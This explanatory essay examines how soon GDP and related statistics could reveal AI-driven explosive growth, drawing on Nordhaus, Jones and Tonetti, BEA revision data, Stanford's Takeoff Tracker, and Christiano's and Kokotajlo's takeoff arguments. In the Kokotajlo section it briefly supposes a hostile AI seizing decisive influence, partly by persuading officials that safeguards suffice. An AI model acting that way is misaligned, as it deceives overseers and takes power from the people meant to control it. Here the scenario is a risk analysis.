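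In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson noted that four of the model's six predictions don't fit the data, that the best estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital are below 1, and that the two successful predictions imply a singularity is at least a century away. He thought the work set a good standard and asked whether anyone could find another simple model of a singularity that fit the data better. In the 2017 revision of his paper, Nordhaus judged the evidence on the elasticity to be ambiguous, so one of the four failures is less certain than Hanson's summary suggests.

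The tests are better at showing that a takeoff had not begun by 2015 than at dating a future one. Extending a slow trend in a straight line assumes a constant pace, but the model predicts acceleration. AI was also far too small in 2015 to affect any of the six measures. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows the same indicators with newer data. Nordhaus's basic condition is that the quantity of information inputs must grow faster than their relative price falls. AI met this condition in 2025, according to Korinek and McKelvey's figures, but new adoption could also account for that.

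### Weak links

Work consists of many tasks, and a business may need all of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits output. In their model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within any task that both can do, but the tasks themselves are strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. They base this value on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor. That elasticity should be higher than the one between tasks, because companies can respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks. One survey found a mean of 0.3 for capital and labor, and more recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87.

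Jones and Tonetti also point to computers, whose share of business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 percent, even as computing power grew enormously. If computers and other inputs are strong complements, that would explain the fall. The earlier rise needs another explanation, such as businesses finding new uses for computers. The data come from a 2024 release and miss most of the AI boom.

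Their most striking calculation concerns infinite productivity. If tasks that earn a share s of income suddenly cost nothing, and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ were 0.5, and by 0.9 percent if σ were 0.3. Jones and Tonetti then assume that tasks a person could do remotely with a computer account for a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of them would raise GDP by about 18 percent if σ were 0.3, and more than triple it if σ were 0.75.

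An 18 percent gain is small for infinite productivity, but spread over 17 years it would add about one percentage point to growth every year, which meets the stricter definition of visibility. *Explosive growth from AI automation* calls such a gain a level effect, a one-time rise in output that doesn't raise growth permanently. If that rise took two decades, it would look like faster growth the whole time.

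Automation raises output more if displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. Suppose people do every task at first, and machines then take over 95 percent of them at no cost. If σ is 0.3 and the displaced workers have nothing else to do, output rises 3.6-fold. If they all move to the remaining 5 percent and are equally good at those tasks, output rises about 72-fold, because each remaining task now has twenty times as many workers. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, includes both extremes. It assumes free movement by default, which gives a relatively aggressive estimate of how fast AI affects the economy. Retraining takes years and not every office worker can become an electrician, so the actual gain probably lies well inside this range.

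### More output per task, or more tasks

Complementary tasks don't prevent AI's share from rising if AI keeps taking over new ones. In the share law, this appears as a change in α. If all tasks matter equally and AI does a fraction β of them, the odds are

odds = (β/(1 − β))^(1/σ) × (A/R)^((σ−1)/σ)

Suppose AI's output doubles every year and σ is 0.3. If AI always does the same tasks, its odds fall by almost 80 percent a year. If the number of tasks it does grows by about 60 percent a year, the odds stay constant. If the number of tasks nearly doubles each year, so that output per task grows no faster than in the rest of the economy, the price of AI's output does not fall and the odds also nearly double. This last result holds for every value of σ.

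*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where machines improve by learning from data. When tasks are complements or weak substitutes, the spread of automation to new tasks outweighs the falling value of tasks already automated, and capital's share of income rises.

History also seems to fit. Most of the benefit of better machines came from using them for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving but nobody had automated a new task after 1950, the United States would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of rising to 42 percent.

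The estimate depends on how many tasks companies automated in each decade. Jones and Tonetti measured this by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. They find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at the same tasks. If automation spread only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

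For AI, the distinction between these two kinds of growth matters more than the value of σ. Korinek and McKelvey's measure of real output combines them, so it can rise as much when a model gives ten times as many answers to familiar questions as when a model takes over new work. If tasks are complements, only taking over new work can keep AI's share rising. You and Bye's account of revenue growth fits this well, since each new ability, such as coding, brought in a new group of customers.

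### Research that speeds itself up

Even a shrinking share can produce accelerating growth if AI's own growth speeds up enough. This could happen if AI helps researchers build better AI. Suppose that each 1 percent increase in AI's output raises its growth rate by ν percent, so that the growth rate is proportional to A^ν. While the sector is small and the tasks it does stay the same, its share is proportional to A^((σ−1)/σ). Its contribution to total growth is the product of the two, and it rises over time only if ν + (σ − 1)/σ is positive, which means

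σ > 1/(1 + ν)

| σ | Lowest ν | What AI's real growth rate must do with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | −1 | fall by less than half |
| 2 | −0.5 | fall by less than 29% |
| 1.25 | −0.2 | fall by less than 13% |
| 1 | 0 | rise |
| 0.5 | 1 | more than double |
| 0.3 | 2.33 | rise more than fivefold |

The top row is the earlier result that linear growth never increases a sector's contribution. With strong complements, the required feedback is extreme. Korinek and McKelvey's figures show little feedback so far. Real AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent in each of 2024 and 2025. Its growth rate therefore changed little while output rose more than twentyfold, which puts ν close to zero. Two years of uncertain data can't rule out stronger feedback later, but they don't support the values in the bottom rows.

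Feedback can also work through the whole economy. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, part of total output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and in research itself. New ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so progress slows unless research spending keeps rising. They combine these effects into one number, Φ. In the long run, 1 percent more total output leads to Φ percent more output per person. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at

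growth per person = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

If Φ is above 1 and research keeps feeding automation, growth accelerates without limit. Fitting Φ to the history of American business gives about 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent, that implies eventual growth of 19 percent a year, while a value of 0.9 implies 9 percent and 0.8 implies 4 percent, so a small error in Φ greatly changes the long-run growth rate. Fitting Φ to the computer industry instead gives about 2.

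Weak links delay the effect in both cases. If AI continues the pattern of American business, growth is still only 2.5 percent a year in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the current trend. If the whole economy automates like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 3 percent of tasks do, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, about 0.5 percent a year.

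Jones and Tonetti cite several earlier studies, including work by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, that found explosive growth possible when AI automates both production and research. The disagreement is mostly about how much of research AI has to automate first. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. Erdil's objection that AI researchers also need real-world data and computing for experiments is a version of the same argument.

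Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the divide between the two groups to weak links. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, on the view that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows for. As of July, Jones's fastest simulated scenario had growth reaching 13 percent in 2040, somewhat higher than in the March version.

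The speed of automation probably explains more of this gap than the elasticity does. In the computer-industry scenario, machines initially take over about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, half of those tasks would be automated in 17 years, compared with three and a half years at 20 percent a year. The 4 percent rate comes from the industry's record between 1987 and 2017, before companies had general-purpose AI. None of the industries that Jones and Tonetti measured reached 20 percent.

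## How soon could the statistics tell, and how much warning would they give?

US GDP growth often varies by a percentage point or more from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and first estimates contain errors of similar size. Anyone looking for AI's effect on total growth has to separate it from both. If that effect doubles every year, the growth figures will be ambiguous for several years, and then growth will leave its normal range within about two years.

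### How much growth varies

The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average. If growth follows a bell curve, about 95 percent of years fall within two standard deviations of the average. BEA's annual growth rates give these figures, in percentage points.

| Period | Average growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2025 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 1985–2025 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2010–2019 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

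The 2010s look calm because the decade had no recession. The middle row is a reasonable guide to the near future because it includes both quiet years and crises.

Revisions add a second kind of noise. Conventional standard errors can't measure how accurate GDP estimates are, so BEA (2024) judges them by how much they later change. BEA (2023) finds that the first estimate of quarterly growth is revised, in either direction, by an average of 0.5 percentage points by the second estimate, 0.6 points by the third and 1.2 points by the latest available figure. The early revisions have become smaller, especially since 2014, and BEA (2026) puts the average change from first to third estimate at 0.52 points for 2000–2024.

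Waiting for the third estimate helps little. Older BEA slides covering 1983 to 2009 show that the first estimate differed from the latest one by 1.31 points on average, and the third by 1.32. Professional forecasters, who made their predictions early in the quarter, missed by 1.6 points, so the first official estimate was only moderately more accurate than their forecasts.

The recent record is typical. The table combines BEA (2026) releases with the current figures that Brown plots, all in percent at annual rates.

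| Quarter | First estimate | Second | Third | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, fourth | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2026, first | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 2026, second | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2026, third | 3.4 | 4.3 | due December 23 | 4.3 |

Economists had expected growth of about 3.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The first estimate was within 0.2 points of that forecast, but the second estimate was 0.9 points higher than the first. Leaving out trade, inventories and government doesn't give a steadier number, because BEA also raised growth in that narrower measure by 0.9 points.

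President Trump alleged that the revision was deliberate and called for an investigation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). But a change of 0.9 points, though large for one month, is smaller than the average eventual revision, and BEA gave specific causes. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software accounted for much of the increase in investment, mainly because of new producer-price data. Revised prices for one product can thus noticeably change the headline growth rate, even if buyers spent no more than BEA first thought.

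Revisions matter less for yearly growth. An extra 0.9 points of annualized growth in one quarter makes output about 0.2 percent higher from that quarter onward. This affects only two quarters of 2026, so it raises growth for the year by about 0.1 points. Over a full year, most of the noise comes from real booms and recessions.

### A doubling effect against constant noise

Suppose AI adds 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first year, its output doubles every year and everything else grows by 2 percent a year. The extra growth then almost doubles each year. If growth has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, a threshold two standard deviations above normal is 3.4 points higher, or total growth of 5.4 percent. The last column gives the chance that a year's growth exceeds this threshold if ordinary fluctuations follow a bell curve.

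| Year | Extra growth (points) | Total growth without noise | Chance of exceeding 5.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 2.3% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.6% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 3.1% | 9% |
| 4 | 2.2 | 4.2% | 24% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 6.3% | 69% |
| 6 | 8.0 | 10.0% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 14.6 | 16.6% | almost 100% |
| 8 | 25.0 | 27.0% | almost 100% |

Extra growth crosses the threshold in year 5, when total growth is 6.3 percent. One year later total growth is 10 percent, two years later almost 17 percent, and three years later 27 percent.

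Detection comes late because the effect starts at less than a tenth of the detection threshold, while the noise stays the same size. The effect has to double between three and four times before it stands out. Once it is near the threshold, each doubling adds as much as the effect's entire previous size, so the chance of detection rises from about one in four to near certainty in two years.

Even in year 5, people could disagree about what the growth figure meant. The economy grew by about 6 percent in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic, and nobody credited AI. A recession that took 4 points off growth in year 5 would leave it at 2.3 percent, the same as in year 1. Year 6 would be harder to dispute, because the United States has not had a year of 10 percent growth since 1948.

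Averaging over several years, the usual way to reduce noise, barely helps here. A four-year average halves the noise if the years are independent, but it also mixes the latest effect with three earlier ones that were a half, a quarter and an eighth as large. This cuts the measured effect to 47 percent of its latest value. Even the best weighting, which counts recent years more heavily, would bring detection forward by only two or three months.

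If AI instead added a steady one percentage point to growth every year, no single year would reveal it, and an observer would need to average about twelve years of growth for the effect to reach two standard deviations. On the slowing path described earlier, where extra growth never quite reaches one point, AI could make the country much richer over a generation without any year looking unusual.

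The noise level shifts the date in the same way as the starting share does. Using the standard deviation for the whole period since 1948 moves the crossing from year 5 to year 6, and using that of the 2010s moves it to year 3. An almost fivefold difference in noise therefore changes the date by three years.

If year 1 is 2027, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic implies extra growth of about 0.3 points, and the crossing comes in 2031. The starting shares considered earlier, from 0.18 to 2.1 percent of GDP, give dates between 2028 and 2032. All these dates assume that the doubling continues and that BEA records the whole effect.

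Publication delays use up much of the remaining warning time. BEA released its first estimate for 2025 on February 20, 2026. On a similar schedule, the 6.3 percent figure for year 5 would appear when the economy was already growing at around 10 percent. Quarterly estimates arrive sooner, but they fluctuate more.

### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

Since total growth responds so late, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) also watches quantities that might respond earlier. Its Takeoff Tracker, launched on June 10, 2026 as part of a set of AI indicators, has twelve measures, each chosen because it should rise if AI is driving the economy toward explosive growth. Three come from Nordhaus's original six tests, and the lab added others, such as real interest rates and electricity generation.

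The Stanford Digital Economy Lab converts every share into the log of its odds, which follows a straight line when the growth gap is constant. The lab then fits a linear trend to each measure, usually on data from 1997 to 2019, and allows deviations from the trend to persist for a while, as they do in business cycles.

To estimate how much a measure might vary by chance, the lab simulates many artificial histories from the fitted trend and refits the trend to each one, which accounts for uncertainty about the trend itself. From these it simulates values for the years after 2019, centered on the trend's level in 2010, as if the trend had been flat since then. The lab then compares the actual data, averaged over a year, with the simulated range. A measure at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of takeoff, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, one at or below the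 20th as evidence against, and anything else as neutral.

In June 2026 the ratings were as follows.

| Rating | Measures |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of labor productivity and of total factor productivity; real interest rates; energy consumption; two measures of how much spending ends up with capital instead of labor along the supply chain |

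The ratings support the lab's view that there is no decisive evidence of takeoff. If the twelve measures were independent and nothing had changed since 2010, two or three would rate mild or strong by chance, and five or more would do so about 7 percent of the time. The measures overlap (software, for example, enters two of them), so five such ratings are less surprising than that.

The two strong ratings are also weaker than they sound. The lab notes that both measures are continuing their historical upward trends. Because the simulated range stays at the 2010 level, a measure that kept rising at its old pace would eventually leave the range. The lab chose this deliberately because it considers a persistent trend toward capital to be evidence in itself. That choice is defensible for studying whether machines are replacing labor over the long run, but the ratings don't show that anything changed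 when AI arrived.

For output growth, the percentile rules are easier to meet than the two-standard-deviation threshold. The 80th percentile of a bell curve is 0.84 standard deviations above the center, and the 95th is 1.64. With the noise used here, those distances are about 1.4 and 2.8 points. In the worked example, output growth would become mild evidence in year 4 and strong evidence in year 5. But even without any AI effect, growth would exceed the 80th percentile in one year out of five.

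Shares can move before total growth does, partly because AI makes up more of a narrow category than of the whole economy. Suppose a country has $100 of business equipment, including $20 of information processing equipment, of which $2 is AI servers. If the servers double and nothing else changes, information processing's share of equipment rises from 20 percent to almost 22, a change a statistician could easily see. Total equipment grows by only 2 percent. If equipment earns 15 percent of national income, then by growth accounting, output would rise by about 0.3 percent.

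Businesses also install equipment before they produce much with it, so the composition of capital changes first. Interest rates could rise even earlier, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and, the lab reasons, would demand higher rates to save. Real rates in June were elevated but within their historical range.

Such an early signal is less conclusive, however, because AI's share can rise without any increase in total output, and capital's share was rising long before modern AI.

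### Christiano's criterion

Some AI researchers use GDP to define how sudden "takeoff" is, meaning the transition from AI having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles (quoted in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, 2020). The idea is that people would then have lived through several years of obviously abnormal growth before the most extreme changes.

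AI Impacts applied the same test to slower growth in the past, looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 B.C. and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 B.C., around the spread of farming. The estimates for those periods are extremely rough, but a fast takeoff would have no parallel in the last five thousand years.

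The share law shows what the criterion requires. Suppose AI's output is multiplied by m every year, the rest of the world economy grows by 2 percent, and the two simply add up. With o for AI's odds, a one-year doubling begins when

1.02 + m × o = 2 × (1 + o), so o = 0.98 ÷ (m − 2)

The takeoff is slow if output at that moment is at least twice what it was four years earlier:

1 + o ≥ 2 × (1.02⁻⁴ + o × m⁻⁴)

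The two sides are equal when m is 3.13. A sector with constant growth therefore meets Christiano's criterion as long as it grows no more than about 3.1-fold a year. If the rest of the world grows by 3 percent instead of 2, the limit rises to about 3.2.

| AI output multiplied yearly by | AI's share when the first four-year doubling ends | AI's share when the first one-year doubling begins | Which comes first |
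|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49% | never | Four-year doubling |
| 2.5 | 47% | 66% | Four-year doubling, by 0.9 years |
| 3 | 46% | 49% | Four-year doubling, by 0.1 years |
| 4 | 46% | 33% | One-year doubling, by 0.4 years |
| 5 | 46% | 25% | One-year doubling, by 0.6 years |

In the top row, total growth approaches 100 percent a year but never reaches it, because the rest of the economy grows more slowly.

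Close to the limit, whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast depends on a few months. With threefold growth, which counts as slow, world output grows by 4.6, 9.3, 22 and 51 percent in the four years before the one-year doubling begins. With fourfold growth, which counts as fast, it grows by 2.6, 4.4, 11 and 35 percent. People in the slow case would see about one more year of visibly abnormal growth. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses two curves to make the same point, that AI can improve gradually and still have no major effect on GDP until it is about to dominate it.

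Recent growth rates in AI revenue fall on both sides of the limit. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.6-fold in 2025, and at its pace from August to October 2026 it would grow about 2.4-fold in a year. Extrapolating these rates would give a borderline case, a fast takeoff and a slow takeoff, respectively.

### What constant growth leaves out

A reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, evidently written by Christiano, also puts the limit at about threefold growth a year. The reply estimates that the output of advanced AI was then growing faster than that, and raises the probability of a fast takeoff from an earlier estimate of 30 percent to 40 or 50 percent. It assigns nearly all of this probability to worlds close to the limit.

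The reply gives several reasons to expect a slower takeoff than in the constant-growth model. People and AI produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, so the effect on output begins earlier. The reply gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that one form of this, where AI handles short tasks well but still needs people for long ones, is enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Research also needs computers and large experiments, which don't double when the supply of AI researchers does. And much of AI's recent growth came from a rapid rise in investment, which is hard to sustain once companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

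Other omitted factors suggest a faster takeoff. If half of all AI works on improving AI, compared with a small minority of people, progress could speed up once AI does the work of millions of people, before it does the work of billions. Each additional unit of computing could also become more valuable as AI systems improve, so revenue might accelerate shortly before the transition.

Another participant thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore, but says they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind. The answer also depends on how one values AI research itself. The person replying thinks the same events will probably count as fast on some measures of output and slow on others.

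### Kokotajlo's objection to watching GDP

A more basic criticism is that GDP may accelerate only after the most important decisions have been made. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo says we should care about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Either an AI system that gained decisive influence or people using AI could cause it.

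The argument is that advances in AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two may require different AI abilities and may follow those abilities after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why the abilities and delays should match.

Kokotajlo describes several ways in which growth could speed up too late to serve as a warning. To speed up the world economy, AI must be cheaper than people in a great many jobs, whereas a political faction might need only one very capable system that costs a million dollars a day to run. Companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors, which can take longer than winning a political struggle. A hostile system might not need to seize power if it could persuade officials that the existing safeguards work and that the people calling for more are paranoid. Rival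 governments might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it would add little to GDP.

European colonialism shows that a decisive shift in power can precede faster economic growth by more than a century. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and Kokotajlo thinks it was already fairly clear who would dominate the world. World output was still on its old trend, though, and growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. The case is weak evidence that AI would follow the same order, because Europe gained power with ships and guns and later raised output with steam engines, while the same AI models might be used for both. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on the analogy.

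One reply is that AI has many more economic uses than ways of causing a catastrophe, so some acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo answers that a noticeable acceleration might require automating about 30 percent of human tasks, and that those could include enough to make a point of no return possible. Another reply is that AI products may take much less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could deploy them widely before much stronger systems exist. Neither side has enough evidence to settle which would come first. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely to come before growth noticeably accelerates, but accepts that the arguments aren't conclusive and that it could come at the same time or years later.

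The detection example adds another reason to doubt that GDP would give much warning. The delays Kokotajlo describes come from deployment, but total growth would respond late even if companies adopted every new system immediately. In year 4 of the example, after three doublings, AI makes up 2.3 percent of the economy, and there is only a one-in-four chance that growth will look abnormal.

### Revenue as an earlier signal

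One argument for using GDP is that it is concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo says the market value of the leading AI projects would be a significantly better measure, though still imperfect. In *paulfchristiano's shortform*, Christiano notes that on both the slow and the fast view, AI has a large effect on total output only shortly before explosive growth. He therefore proposes watching AI revenue, or AI spending, which depends less on accounting choices.

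On the slow view, revenue should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before explosive growth begins. On the fast view, it should be lower at that point, and Christiano uses a range from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Reaching $1 billion without explosive growth rules out the first third of that range, and reaching $100 billion rules out two thirds. At $131 billion, where OpenAI and Anthropic stood at the end of October, almost 70 percent is ruled out. By Christiano's reasoning, this roughly triples the initial odds of the slow view relative to the fast one.

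A critic in the same discussion rejects the calculation, arguing that someone can expect a future kind of AI to take off quickly without predicting the revenue of today's language models. The critic compares this to the conservation of energy, which doesn't determine how fast tritium decays, and adds that people could always foresee at least $1 billion of useful work for ordinary AI, since translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry. Christiano replies that if today's kind of AI transforms the world first, takeoff is slow whatever comes later, so anyone who expects a fast takeoff must also expect current systems to stall at some level.

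The critic is right that the factor of three depends on a prediction that advocates of fast takeoff never made. Revenue is still a much earlier signal than GDP, because a doubling from $50 billion to $100 billion is obvious in company accounts but adds less than 0.2 percentage points to American growth. Revenue would not work as a warning in the case Kokotajlo describes, where governments keep their best systems to themselves, because those systems would earn nothing.
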